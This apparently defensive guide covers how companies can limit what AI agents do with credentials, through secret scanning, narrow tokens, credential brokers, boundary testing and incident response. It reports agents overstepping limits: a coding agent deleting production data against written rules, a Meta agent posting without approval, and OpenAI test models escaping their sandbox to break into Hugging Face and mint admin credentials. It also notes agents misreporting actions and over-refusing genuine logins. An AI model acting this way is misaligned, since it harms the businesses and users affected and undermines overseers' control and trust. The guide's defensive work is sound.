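A scanner that matches patterns can reliably recognise Google's API keys, because they begin with the same four characters. But a database password that an engineer made up from two words and a number looks like ordinary text. The scanner can search for the word "password" next to it, but the agent may have written "log in as admin with" instead. Patterns can also miss a key that someone has encoded, as in one skill that Chen and colleagues describe, and a text scanner can't read a password in a screenshot. Patterns for secrets usually miss customers' names, confidential prices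 and planted instructions too.

Broader patterns catch more secrets but also raise more false alarms. Radware's patterns flagged 24,441 files, but the researchers ended up with only about 400 real credentials. Engineers would soon turn off a scanner that interrupted their work this often. A simpler rule for memory files, which doesn't depend on patterns, is that the agent should save where to find a credential and never the credential itself.

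A memory scanner also does not remove the other copies. In the example, it might block the note, but the password would still be in the transcript and the saved approval.

#### Shorten retention

The administrator should have old transcripts deleted automatically, choose the shortest retention period the provider offers, and exclude transcript folders from long-term backups. Claude Code has a setting for how many days it keeps local transcripts.

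The drawback is that investigators may need a transcript to find out what a misled agent did. The log of tool calls that the NSA recommends for MCP servers can provide some of this information, but it records the exact parameters of each call, which can include passwords. The logging software should replace known secret values with a placeholder before it writes anything, and only the people who investigate incidents should be able to open the log.

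#### Scan the files that already exist

A first scan should cover memory and instruction files, saved approvals, shared agent settings, MCP settings and transcripts, both on employees' machines and in repositories. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that Apiiro also found secrets in agents' chat transcripts that developers had stored in repositories. The scan should also cover each repository's history, its forks and any packages the company has published.

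Secret scanners may need new settings to find passwords and keys in agents' files. Radware warns that many don't check agents' instruction files by default. TechTalks reports Lakera's finding that scanners often miss approval files because the secrets there are embedded in commands. An administrator can test a scanner by planting a fake key in each kind of file.

Screenshots need a separate search. Glow advises starting with the personal GitHub accounts of people who work on the company's private projects, including those who have left. Agents also attached images to software releases, and those images don't appear in a repository's list of files.

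#### Rotate whatever the scan finds

Rotating a credential means replacing it and cancelling the old one. Apiiro advises doing this before cleaning up the files, because deleting a file doesn't remove copies that other people have already made. Sonar cites a 2025 Verizon report in which companies took a median of 94 days to deal with a secret leaked in a public repository, whereas the thief in the decoy test needed ten seconds.

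In the example, the engineer should change the database password before editing any of the seven places, and give the new one only to the invoice server. The old password can then stay in the backup until the backup expires, as long as nobody has used that password for another system.

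## Give the agent narrow, short-lived credentials

An agent may still find a key it wasn't meant to have, and the damage then depends on what the key permits. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live data of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. This appears to be the nine-second deletion in Cyera's collection. PocketOS founder Jer Crane described it about 30 hours later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

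The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It searched for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deletions. Deleting the volume erased the production data and its backups.

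The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and helped the firms rebuild newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reported that Railway later recovered the missing data.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He and Crane agree that the token was on the user's machine and had far more power than its job required, but they disagree about whether PocketOS could have chosen a weaker one. Crane says every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning it could do anything. Abdelwahab says this token covered the whole account, but that Railway also offered tokens for a single workspace, project or environment. He concedes that the set-up process didn't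 make the right choice obvious.

Both may be partly right. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists limit where a program can act but not what it can do there. Only Railway's OAuth option, which is designed for outside applications, has more detailed permissions. So PocketOS could have had a token limited to one project, but probably not an ordinary token that could only manage domains.

PocketOS had also given the agent written rules against destructive commands. Afterwards, the agent wrote that it had broken them and had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but the rules clearly didn't prevent the deletion, which a refusal from Railway's API would have stopped.

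### Would a different token have stopped the deletion?

Suppose PocketOS had used one of four alternatives.

| Alternative | Would it have stopped the deletion? |
|---|---|
| A token that can only manage domains | Yes |
| A token that expires after an hour | Almost certainly, unless someone had just created it |
| A token that works only in staging | Yes, if the agent could find no other token |
| A person's approval for every deletion | Probably, if the request showed what the volume contained |

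The domain-only token is the most dependable because it doesn't rely on timing or anyone's attention. The agent would have sent the same request and received an error. The bookings would have survived, though the agent could still have removed customers' domains and taken their sites offline.

An expired token is useless to anyone who finds it later. Crane doesn't say when PocketOS created this one, but Abdelwahab calls it long-lived, and it was left over from other work, so a one-hour lifetime would probably have prevented the deletion. But a short lifetime doesn't help if an agent receives a fresh token for its own task and misuses it immediately. The deletion took nine seconds, and no practical expiry time is that short.

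Giving the agent a staging token might not have been enough. If PocketOS had left the domain token in its file, the agent could have tried the staging token, received an error and gone looking for a stronger one. Limiting the domain token to one environment might not have helped either, because that environment would presumably have been production, where customers' domains point.

An approval step works only if the agent can't complete it itself. Crane suggests sending the request by another route, such as email or text message. An agent with access to the mailbox could approve an emailed request, and a browser agent could click a button on a web page, as Hossen's agents did. The request also has to make clear what the action would delete. A tired engineer might approve "delete staging volume", but probably not "delete the production database and all its backups".

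Railway also changed its API to limit the damage from such mistakes. The API used to delete data immediately, but it now waits 48 hours, as the dashboard already did, so users can undo a deletion. An administrator should look for this kind of delay when choosing a service for an agent, though it can't undo a leak.

### Five ways to give an agent authority

The support worker's agent also needs permission to look up invoices. The employer can grant this permission in five ways, which differ most in how easily someone can later stop the agent and find out what it did.

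| Method | What the log shows | How to revoke access | What a misled agent can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee's own login | Only the employee | End the employee's sessions on the site | Anything the employee can do there |
| A shared service account | One account for every agent that uses it | Change its password or key, which stops all those agents | Anything that any of their jobs requires |
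| An OAuth grant | Usually the application and the employee | Remove the application from the account | Anything within the granted scope, even after the employee goes home |
| A separate agent identity with delegated rights | The agent and the employee it acts for | Disable the agent, or withdraw one employee's delegation | Anything that both the agent and the employee may do |
| A credential broker | The broker records the login, but the site usually records only the employee | Block further logins in the broker and end open sessions | Anything the open session allows |

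Letting the agent use the employee's own login requires no set-up, but nobody can tell from the log which actions were the agent's, and revoking the agent's access interrupts the employee's work. Changing the password may not end that access, because some sites leave existing sessions open.

A service account is an account for a program instead of a person. It separates the agent's actions from the employee's, but companies often share one account among several programs. The account then accumulates the permissions that all of those programs need. If a support agent and a billing agent share an account, an attacker can write a support ticket that makes the support agent use the billing agent's permissions. The administrator may also hesitate to disable the account in an emergency, because other systems would stop working. Giving each agent its own account avoids most of these problems.

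An agent identity with delegated rights works best for an agent that serves several people. Suppose a company's login server supports token exchange, an extension of OAuth. A support worker logs in and asks the agent for an invoice. The agent sends the login server its own credential and proof of the worker's login. The login server returns a token that names both the worker and the agent, covers reading invoices and expires after ten minutes. The invoice server allows only what both the worker and the agent are permitted to do, so if the worker can approve refunds but the agent can't, the agent can't approve one on the worker's behalf.

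This takes more work than the other methods, because the invoice server has to process the token and apply both sets of rights. Many office applications don't support this. For those, the employer can approximate it by giving the agent a separate, limited account in each application, although that may require an extra licence and the log won't record which employee gave the agent its task.

Unlike the other four, a broker changes only who handles the password. It usually opens a session in the employee's own account, but it can log the agent in to a limited account just as well.

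### Old grants and the Salesloft Drift theft

A thief can also use an OAuth grant that nobody has revoked. Drift, a website chat product owned by the sales software company Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that let it read and update its customers' Salesforce accounts. Over about ten days in August 2025, thieves who had stolen these tokens used them to export data from many of those accounts. Google's threat researchers estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected.

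The tokens were genuine, so the thieves' requests appeared to come from an application that Salesforce customers had approved, and the thieves didn't have to trick a chatbot or an employee. They then searched the exported data for passwords and cloud keys that could open further systems. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the Drift tokens on August 20, and customers had to replace any credentials in the stolen records.

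A company that had stopped using Drift would have been just as exposed if it had left the grant active. An administrator can prevent this by giving every grant an owner and an end date, then removing it on that date unless the owner asks to keep it.

Short-lived access tokens alone may not prevent this kind of theft, because an application with a long-lasting grant usually also holds a refresh token. A thief who steals the refresh token can keep requesting new access tokens. A narrower scope would have limited what the thieves could export. Some services can also restrict a grant to the supplier's own network addresses, so that a thief can use a stolen token only from inside the supplier's systems.

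Customers also depend on their supplier's security. One break-in at Salesloft exposed hundreds of customers, and the same could happen at any company that holds tokens for other people's agents.

### Agents often give passwords to the wrong site

Some employers give an agent the password itself, perhaps in the task description, so the agent has to recognise fake login pages when it logs in. In *CredLeakBench*, Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues (2026) measured how well seven models do this. They invented 15 services, including banks, shops and health portals, and gave agents made-up passwords for them. Each fake page had a genuine counterpart, so they could also count how often an agent wrongly refused to log in to a genuine page.

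The fake pages used eight tricks, including misspelled addresses, look-alike characters and putting the service's name under an unrelated domain. When the user supplied the link and asked the agent to log in, the share of fake pages on which agents submitted private information ranged from 19.9% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 76.7% for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with downloadable weights. Agents that logged in often also entered the identity or financial details requested on the next page.

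These rates somewhat overstate the danger for the better models. One of the eight tricks was an unencrypted page at the correct address. Ahmed and colleagues count a login there as a leak, but an attacker could steal the password only by intercepting the connection. Calculated from the published results without those pages, Sonnet 5's rate would be about 10%, and Llama's would still be about 76%.

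The agents did much better when the researchers gave them the service's official domain and told them to compare it with the page's domain before entering a password.

| Model | Leaks without guidance | Leaks with the domain check | Genuine logins missed without guidance | Genuine logins missed with the domain check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31.2% | 12.5% | 25.5% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.9% | 12.0% | 18.8% | 0.0% |
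| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 64.1% | 25.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 71.9% | 22.4% | 25.0% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 83.3% | 20.3% | 14.1% | 7.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 71.9% | 5.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.5% | 54.7% | 3.1% | 0.0% |

Five of the seven models leaked less and completed more genuine logins. This is unusual, because most measures that make an agent more careful also make it less useful. When users merely asked GPT-5-mini to be cautious, its leaks fell by 50.5 percentage points compared with a neutral request, but its genuine logins fell by 46.9 points. General advice to act safely and use good judgement had little effect, and Opus 4.8 leaked slightly more when given it.

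Having the official domain probably made the difference. Most of the genuine logins that the Claude and GPT models missed were in tasks where the user asked them to check the address first. Without the official address to compare it with, an agent could only guess or refuse. An employer that tells an agent to "watch out for phishing" should therefore also give it a list of official addresses.

The check still depends on the model carrying it out. The weaker models often gave passwords to the wrong site even when they had the official domain. Agents that compared addresses tended to ignore whether the page was encrypted. Fake pages that relied on this made up 12.5% of the total, almost exactly the rate at which the two Claude models still leaked credentials. An administrator can prevent most of these remaining leaks by setting the browser to refuse unencrypted pages.

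In another test, the agents sorted an inbox while holding the passwords for several accounts, and nobody asked them to log in to anything. All seven models still leaked sometimes, at a rate of 1.8% for the two Claude models and 40.1% for Qwen3.5-9B. Many agents also left genuine requests undone, and Opus 4.8 left 88.3% of them undone. The researchers count these as false refusals, but some employers would prefer an agent that leaves logins to them.

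In one test, a phishing email mentioned a real unpaid bill or other pending task. The best model reached the genuine site without leaking anything in only 27.7% of cases. Opus 4.8 never did, but it raised the matter with the user in 722 of 768 cases, which seems like a good outcome for a company that wants to control logins.

The tests used simplified pages and none of the protections in commercial browser agents, so a real product might leak less often. But the results are a good reason to have ordinary software check the address, since it performs the same comparison every time.

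### How a credential broker signs in

Password managers store the site's address with each password and offer the password only on a matching page. 1Password (2026) extended this from people to agents on October 22 with 1Password for Agents. The company says it is working with Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and other agent makers.

1Password explains its integration with Claude in the most detail. A login takes these steps.

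1. The user connects the Claude desktop app to 1Password once. 1Password checks the app's digital signature to make sure that Anthropic published it.
2. When Claude starts a new session, 1Password issues keys for that session only. Another session can't use logins approved for this one.
3. Claude reaches a login page, names the site and may give a reason for signing in.
4. 1Password shows the request to the user, who can approve it, choose a different login or refuse.
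5. 1Password sends the approved login, encrypted, to its own browser extension. The extension keeps it in memory and never writes it to disk.
6. Claude stops reading the page. The extension checks that the page matches a website saved with the login, fills in the password and submits the form.
7. If the submission fails, the extension clears the form before Claude looks again. If it succeeds, Claude continues on the logged-in page.

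1Password treats Claude's stated reason as an unverified claim, so a hostile page can't get a password released just by supplying a convincing reason, though that reason might still persuade the user. The extension discards the stored login when the task ends or the browser closes, and after nine hours at most. 1Password also removes its buttons and suggestions from any tab Claude is operating, so Claude can't click them to get a password the user hasn't approved.

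1Password acknowledges that the design has limits. Malware running under the user's account could interfere with it. The website still receives the password, and any script on the login page might too.

Companies should check which integrations they can use. According to 1Password's product page, the new integrations for personal agents are being introduced for individual and family accounts, and some still have a waiting list. The Claude integration is also open to business customers, but it is in beta and runs only on Macs. Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude* says it is off by default for Team and Enterprise plans. The company's 1Password administrator can also forbid employees to use it.

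### Saved logins in ChatGPT

OpenAI took a similar approach in August, when it added a sign-in form to ChatGPT's cloud browser. The form keeps the user's login details from the model, and ChatGPT doesn't store them, according to the company's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026).

Since December 2, ChatGPT's "dots", assistants that keep working between conversations, have also been able to use saved logins. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), quoting OpenAI's release notes and help pages, says the login can come from ChatGPT's own password manager, 1Password or the password manager on the user's phone. The user approves the login, and the dot stays signed in until the session expires. OpenAI hasn't published a list of supported websites.

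According to OpenAI's help page for the cloud browser, a second model checks each sign-in request for signs of phishing before the user sees it, a step that 1Password's description lacks. The user can also check the address and the live page before continuing. The second model may catch a fake page the user would miss, but CredLeakBench is a reason not to rely on a model's judgement alone. When the user types in a password, there is no saved address to compare with the page's address, so the user has to notice if it is wrong.

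For 1Password logins, OpenAI says the model isn't shown the password. That protection doesn't cover a password that an employee pastes into the chat or leaves in a document the dot reads. Employees need to know the difference, because pasting a password may feel as natural as using the form.

OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says that dots are on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise, but it doesn't say whether the saved-login feature is also on. Administrators should check this before employees start connecting work accounts, even if they never requested the feature.

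### The session stays open after the password is gone

Suppose the support worker approves a CRM login at 9 a.m. so that the agent can look up an invoice. The broker fills in the password without showing it to the model, and the CRM keeps the browser signed in for 12 hours. At 3 p.m., the agent reads a ticket containing a hostile instruction to export the customer list. Because the browser is still signed in, the agent could export the list without the password or the broker.

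1Password states in its list of accepted risks that its guarantees end once the agent has a session, and that the agent maker's safeguards have to cover the rest. The nine-hour limit applies to the stored password, while the website decides how long the session lasts. The broker therefore protects the password from theft and from reuse on other sites, but it doesn't narrow the agent's access or, on its own, make it short-lived.

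ChatGPT's dots have the same limitation, and they work for longer without supervision. OpenAI has dots hand control to the user for the most sensitive actions, such as changing a password or transferring money, and says they are designed to ask before a payment or booking. These safeguards don't cover many other harmful actions, including reading private records and sending them elsewhere. Xcelcor also reports that users can't view or delete a dot's individual memories, so they would struggle to find a planted instruction before the dot used it in a signed-in account.

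Some websites require the password again before a sensitive step, such as creating an API key. A broker can weaken this protection because the employee no longer has to stop and type the password, and can pass the check for the agent with one click. The employee may also assume that the session has expired. Employees should therefore look at what the agent is doing when a second login request appears in the middle of a task.

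The employer can shorten the session by having the agent log out when it finishes, or by setting a shorter time limit if the application lets administrators do so. In ChatGPT, clearing a site's cookies in the cloud browser settings signs the dot out. The broker can narrow the session by logging the agent in to an account with fewer rights. In the example, a CRM account that can open only one invoice at a time and can't export anything would prevent the agent from carrying out the instruction in the ticket, even if the session stayed open all day.

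A broker can do more for programs that use APIs, because it can check every request. The agent sends the broker a request without a token, and the broker adds the token and forwards the request only if the operation is on a list of allowed operations. At PocketOS, such a broker could have allowed changes to domains and blocked the deletion of a volume, even though Railway's token permitted both. The token would have had to be stored only in the broker, because an agent that found it elsewhere could have used it to call Railway directly.

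Products for this are still fairly new. 1Password (2026) put a separate Credential Broker for machines and agents into private beta in June, starting with GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs for programmers. Railway's MCP server instead gives agents short-lived tokens and lets the user choose which projects the tokens cover. An agent can still misuse any tool that changes something, so Abdelwahab goes too far in saying that the server's fixed set of tools means an agent can't "go rogue". But the arrangement would have kept the token off PocketOS's disk.

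### What the standards cover so far

A website that can't tell an agent from its user can't give them different rights. To fix this, agent makers, login providers and applications have to agree on how an agent identifies itself and shows whom it is working for.

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, published *Identity Management for Agentic AI* in October 2025. The paper finds that OAuth and related standards already handle simpler cases, such as an agent that works inside one company for a user who has just logged in. It recommends delegation over impersonation, so that a token identifies both the agent and the user.

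Limiting credentials is harder when agents cross company boundaries, keep working after the user has left or pass tasks to other agents. Suppose the support agent asks a billing agent to check a payment, and the billing agent asks a bank's agent. Each should receive no more authority than the one before it, and the bank should be able to trace the request back to the support worker. If the employer revokes the support agent's access, the other two should lose theirs as well. These agents may belong to three companies with different login systems, which don't yet have a common way to do all of this.

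The paper also discusses the habit of approving requests without reading them. It favours policies that an administrator sets in advance, with individual approval for the riskiest actions.

The US standards agency NIST began work on the same questions in February 2026, when its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. The center proposes to test existing standards, including OAuth, in realistic company set-ups and publish practical guidance. It asked companies for comments, including on how to identify an agent, limit its authority, record its actions and link them to a person. The paper sets no requirements, so a supplier that cites it to claim compliance with "NIST's agent identity standard" should explain what that claim means.

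Better standards would improve logs and make revocation easier, but a token that proves the support agent is acting for a particular worker is the same whether the agent is following that worker's instructions or instructions in a stranger's ticket.

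## Test the boundaries, read the logs and revoke access

A setting can look right and still fail. For example, a new chat in a shared browser may still show the previous user's page. Before the agent handles real data, administrators can find many such faults by trying to cross each boundary with test accounts and invented customer data.

| Boundary | What the tester does | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
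| Private data | Plants a fake password that exists nowhere else, then gives the agent ordinary tasks | The password never turns up anywhere else, and nobody tries to use it |
| Browser reset | Signs in as one test user, runs the reset, then starts work as another | Every site asks for a login, and nothing of the first user's remains |
| Tunnel | Requests an internal address that isn't an approved MCP server | The request fails, and the machine at that address records no connection |
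| Credential | Repeats a working request after the token has expired | The service returns an error and no data |
| Outsiders' text | Adds a harmless instruction to a ticket or page | The agent does its task and ignores the instruction |

Each test needs a version that should succeed. If a request to an internal address fails, the tunnel may have blocked it, or the machine at that address may be off. The tester should therefore open the address from inside the network first. Similarly, before testing whether an expired token is rejected, the tester should use it once while it is still valid.

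When software outside the model enforces a boundary, it is better to test it by explicitly ordering the agent to break the rule, or by sending the forbidden request without a model. If the agent declines, the tester still doesn't know whether the tunnel would have blocked the request.

### Details that decide whether a test is any good

The tester should plant a different fake password in each place where the agent could find one, so that a leaked password shows where the leak started. These places include environment variables, where the coding assistant that Udinmwen describes found live passwords. The pass condition also has to define what counts as a leak. A password should never reach the model provider, but a customer record has to reach it if the agent's job is to read that record.

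Searching logs for the fake password can miss copies. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, had this problem after agents broke into its systems in July 2026. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the company's findings by the IT firm noze, a simple scan of the logs recovered only 25% of the secrets because the agents had encoded their traffic. A fake login that raises an alarm when anyone tries it avoids part of this problem. SANS, which trains security staff, recommends leaving such decoys in place permanently, because agents can't easily tell them from real credentials and defenders can be fairly sure that an alarm isn't false.

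For the reset test, the first user should leave as much behind as possible, including a downloaded file, a half-written form and a note in the agent's memory. The tester can also copy the first user's session cookie before the reset and try it afterwards to check whether the website has ended the session. Running several users at once also helps, because a pool of browsers may mix them up only when it is busy. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) describes internal posts in which Meta employees worried that the company's Muse agent could be mixing up conversations between accounts and exposing private data. Testers can look for this kind of fault with little effort by using two accounts.

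The tunnel test should go through every tool the agent has, especially any that can fetch web addresses.

The tester should also revoke a token before it expires and measure how long it keeps working. Some services check only a token's signature and expiry time, so a revoked token works until it expires. The administrator needs to know that delay before an emergency.

The harmless instruction could be for whoever handles the ticket to open a certain page on the company's own test site. The site's log shows whether the agent opened it. An agent passes if it mentions the instruction to the employee but doesn't follow it. The ticket should look like a normal one, because the agents in Hossen's study approved less on pages whose labels made them look like a test.

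### What 300 clean trials show

A few trials on each service are enough to check whether an expired token still works, but testing whether a model follows a planted instruction takes many trials because its behavior varies from run to run.

If the agent ignores the instruction in all 300 independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 1%, because an agent with a true failure rate of 1% would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.05). With no failures, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so 30 trials give about 10% and 3,000 give 0.1%. A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%.

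If the agent reads 50 hostile pages and each has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 39%. The true rate may be much lower than 1%, but 300 trials can't establish that. With 3,000 clean trials, the limit would fall to 0.1% per page, and the chance of at least one success in 50 pages would be about 5%.

Independence is hard to achieve. If the tester runs one ticket 300 times, the limit applies only to that ticket. Running 300 different tickets is better, but the limit still covers only attacks like the ones the tester thought of.

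Even this is optimistic when attackers adapt. If one wording in 1,000 fools the agent every time and the others never do, a tester who tries 300 random wordings has a 74% chance of seeing no failures and reporting a limit of 1%. An attacker with the same product can keep trying until a wording works, which takes about 1,000 attempts on average, and then post only that wording, which will work on every page that carries it. The large gap between Anthropic's fixed and adaptive tests suggests that this is a practical problem.

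A retest can also mislead administrators if they rewrite the agent's instructions after a failure and rerun the same tickets, because the new instructions may work only on those tickets. Retests need new tickets, and so do tests of a new version of the model or browser.

### Count the combinations again

The sales employee's agent started with 120 combinations of source, private store and channel. Suppose the administrator now gives it one job, answering enquiries from the company's website. The agent gets its own browser profile, a list of allowed sites and a limited CRM account.

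- The only outsiders' text it reads is the enquiries.
- It can read customer records in the CRM, and contracts and price lists on the shared drive.
- It can send data only by replying to the address on the enquiry, after the employee confirms the reply.

That leaves 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 combinations. If the agent also can't delete CRM records or change files on the drive, the only irreversible change left is sending a customer a binding quote, and only one of the 16 pairs of source and change remains.

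The employee loses a good deal of help. The agent can no longer sort incoming email, arrange meetings, look things up in the company chat, fill in forms on other websites, book travel or research a company before a sales call. A second agent in a temporary browser without logins could do the research, and its own count is zero because it has no private data to read. But if the employee pastes its findings into the CRM, text from strangers' web pages gets in too, and that text becomes a second source for the first agent.

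One of the two remaining combinations is how an enquiry got the agent to reveal a competitor's discount. The employee's confirmation is the main protection there, so replacing the contracts with a standard price list would be sensible if the agent can still do its job.

A smaller table also makes testing practical. At 300 trials per combination and two minutes per trial, testing two combinations takes 20 hours of agent time, while testing 120 would take 50 days.

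### Tell the agent from its user in the log

In March 2026, a software engineer at Meta used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted an answer there without the engineer's approval, according to The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*. Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta*, quoting The Verge, adds that the answer was wrong and was meant only for the engineer.

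Another employee followed it. For nearly two hours, employees without authorisation could open systems holding sensitive company and user data, as The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity level. A spokesperson said nobody had mishandled user data.

"Rogue" seems too strong a word for an agent that answered a question in the wrong place. The post went beyond its task, but an employee made the change that exposed the data. The log of the exposed systems would presumably have named that employee correctly, without showing why the employee made the change. If the agent posts from the engineer's account, the forum's log makes it look as if the engineer wrote the advice.

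To reconstruct such a case, an investigator needs the following for each action:

- the person who gave the task and the agent session that acted, in separate fields
- whether a person's click, the agent's own decision or a schedule set off the action
- the tickets, pages and files the agent had read by then
- the exact request and the service's reply, with secrets removed
- any approval, with the name of the approver and the text on the approval screen
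- a link to the agent's advice, if a person made the change because of it

The last item matters most in the Meta case, but software can't supply it reliably. An employer could add a field for it to the form staff fill in before changing access settings. Filling it in might also prompt someone to check the advice first.

When an agent uses an employee's login, most websites can't supply the first item either. The agent's own software then has to record it, and an investigator has to match that record with the website's log by time. Giving the agent a separate account makes its actions much easier to trace. The administrator can test this by having an employee and the agent make the same edit, then asking a colleague to work out from the logs who made which.

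The log should come from the services and the software around the model, because the agent's own account may be wrong. Some of Hossen's agents reported granting access when they hadn't. Responders at Hugging Face had to sort through more than 17,000 events that, according to SANS, included agents' monologues and harmless code that looked like malware. The log should also be stored where the agent can't write to it, so that a misled agent can't delete its traces.

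A log that long has to be read with software, and commercial AI models may refuse the task. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says commercial models refused to analyse the attack because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own machines, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials to another company. A company that plans to use a model to read its logs should test it on an old log before an incident.

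### The order of response

When someone suspects that an outsider has misled an agent, or that the agent has overstepped its task, the order of the steps matters.

1. **Stop the agent.** This includes scheduled runs, cloud sessions and copies on other computers. The administrator should also close its route through the tunnel, and save copies of its memory, transcripts and logs before anyone cleans them.
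2. **End its sessions.** The administrator logs the account out on every device at each website the agent used. Closing the browser isn't enough.
3. **Revoke tokens and grants.** The administrator removes the agent's access, along with any application, webhook, forwarding rule or user account that the agent added.
4. **Clean its memory.** Staff restore a memory file from before the incident and delete the browser profile, saved approvals and any other files the agent left.
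5. **Rotate keys.** Staff replace the passwords and keys the agent could read. If they did this before cleaning, the agent might pick up the new keys while a planted instruction was still in its memory.
6. **Restore data.** This comes last because anyone who still had access could damage the restored copy too.

The exception is a key that an outsider may already have. The administrator should cancel it at once, even if that stops a service from working, and issue the replacement after the cleaning.

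Changing the password may not remove the agent's or the attacker's access. A session cookie remains valid unless the website cancels old sessions when the password changes. A connected application may also keep reading the account, because the provider stores its OAuth grant separately from the password. API keys often work independently of the password too.

Services differ in whether changing a password ends existing access, so the administrator should change the password on a test account and check whether the agent's browser and a connected application still have access. Changing the password is still necessary if the agent could have read it.

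### Revocation and delay at Hugging Face

The July intrusion shows that a company can be slow to recognise its own agents' work. OpenAI models taking a test of hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test, and the models were far more capable attackers than a misled office agent, but revoking access poses similar problems in both cases.

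The agents first used 14 Hugging Face user credentials that were publicly exposed and still worked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they then took credentials for databases, messaging, code repositories, cloud services and Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines. Hugging Face revoked and replaced the affected credentials and tokens, began replacing other secrets as a precaution, and advised its users to replace their access tokens. The wider replacement makes sense because investigators can rarely be sure they have found every secret an intruder read.

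The intrusion ended on July 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's technical report says that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate its agents. On July 20, it found Hugging Face credentials among files it had preserved and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI then learned Hugging Face had already revoked them because the intruder had used them.

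OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion seven days after it ended and four days after the public disclosure. The preserved files helped make the link, which is a good reason to copy evidence before cleaning the affected systems.

There had been earlier chances to intervene. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, and the responders traced it to an evaluation run but advised that they didn't need to stop it. On July 5, OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials after an outage, then resumed the evaluations two days later. In May, a team had seen agents reach the internet without permission, but the leaders of the July response didn't realize how significant it was that the agents were communicating with one another. Several of Hugging Face's security tools also raised signals during the attack, noze reports, but nobody put them together in time.

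The delay gave OpenAI's agents time to gain more access inside the company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on July 19, agents in a separate run found signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential. A service uses a signing key to mark its tokens as genuine, so anyone who has the key can make new ones. Revoking individual tokens doesn't help until someone replaces the key. The responders also had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, which would not have appeared on a list of credentials OpenAI had issued.

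Other companies' systems can also need attention. OpenAI (2026) said in an update that its models had used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services during the incident, and that it was notifying the owners of those services.

Much of the attack on Hugging Face took place over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. An employer with a single support agent can prepare by timing how long the person on call one Saturday takes to stop a test agent, end its sessions and revoke its tokens.
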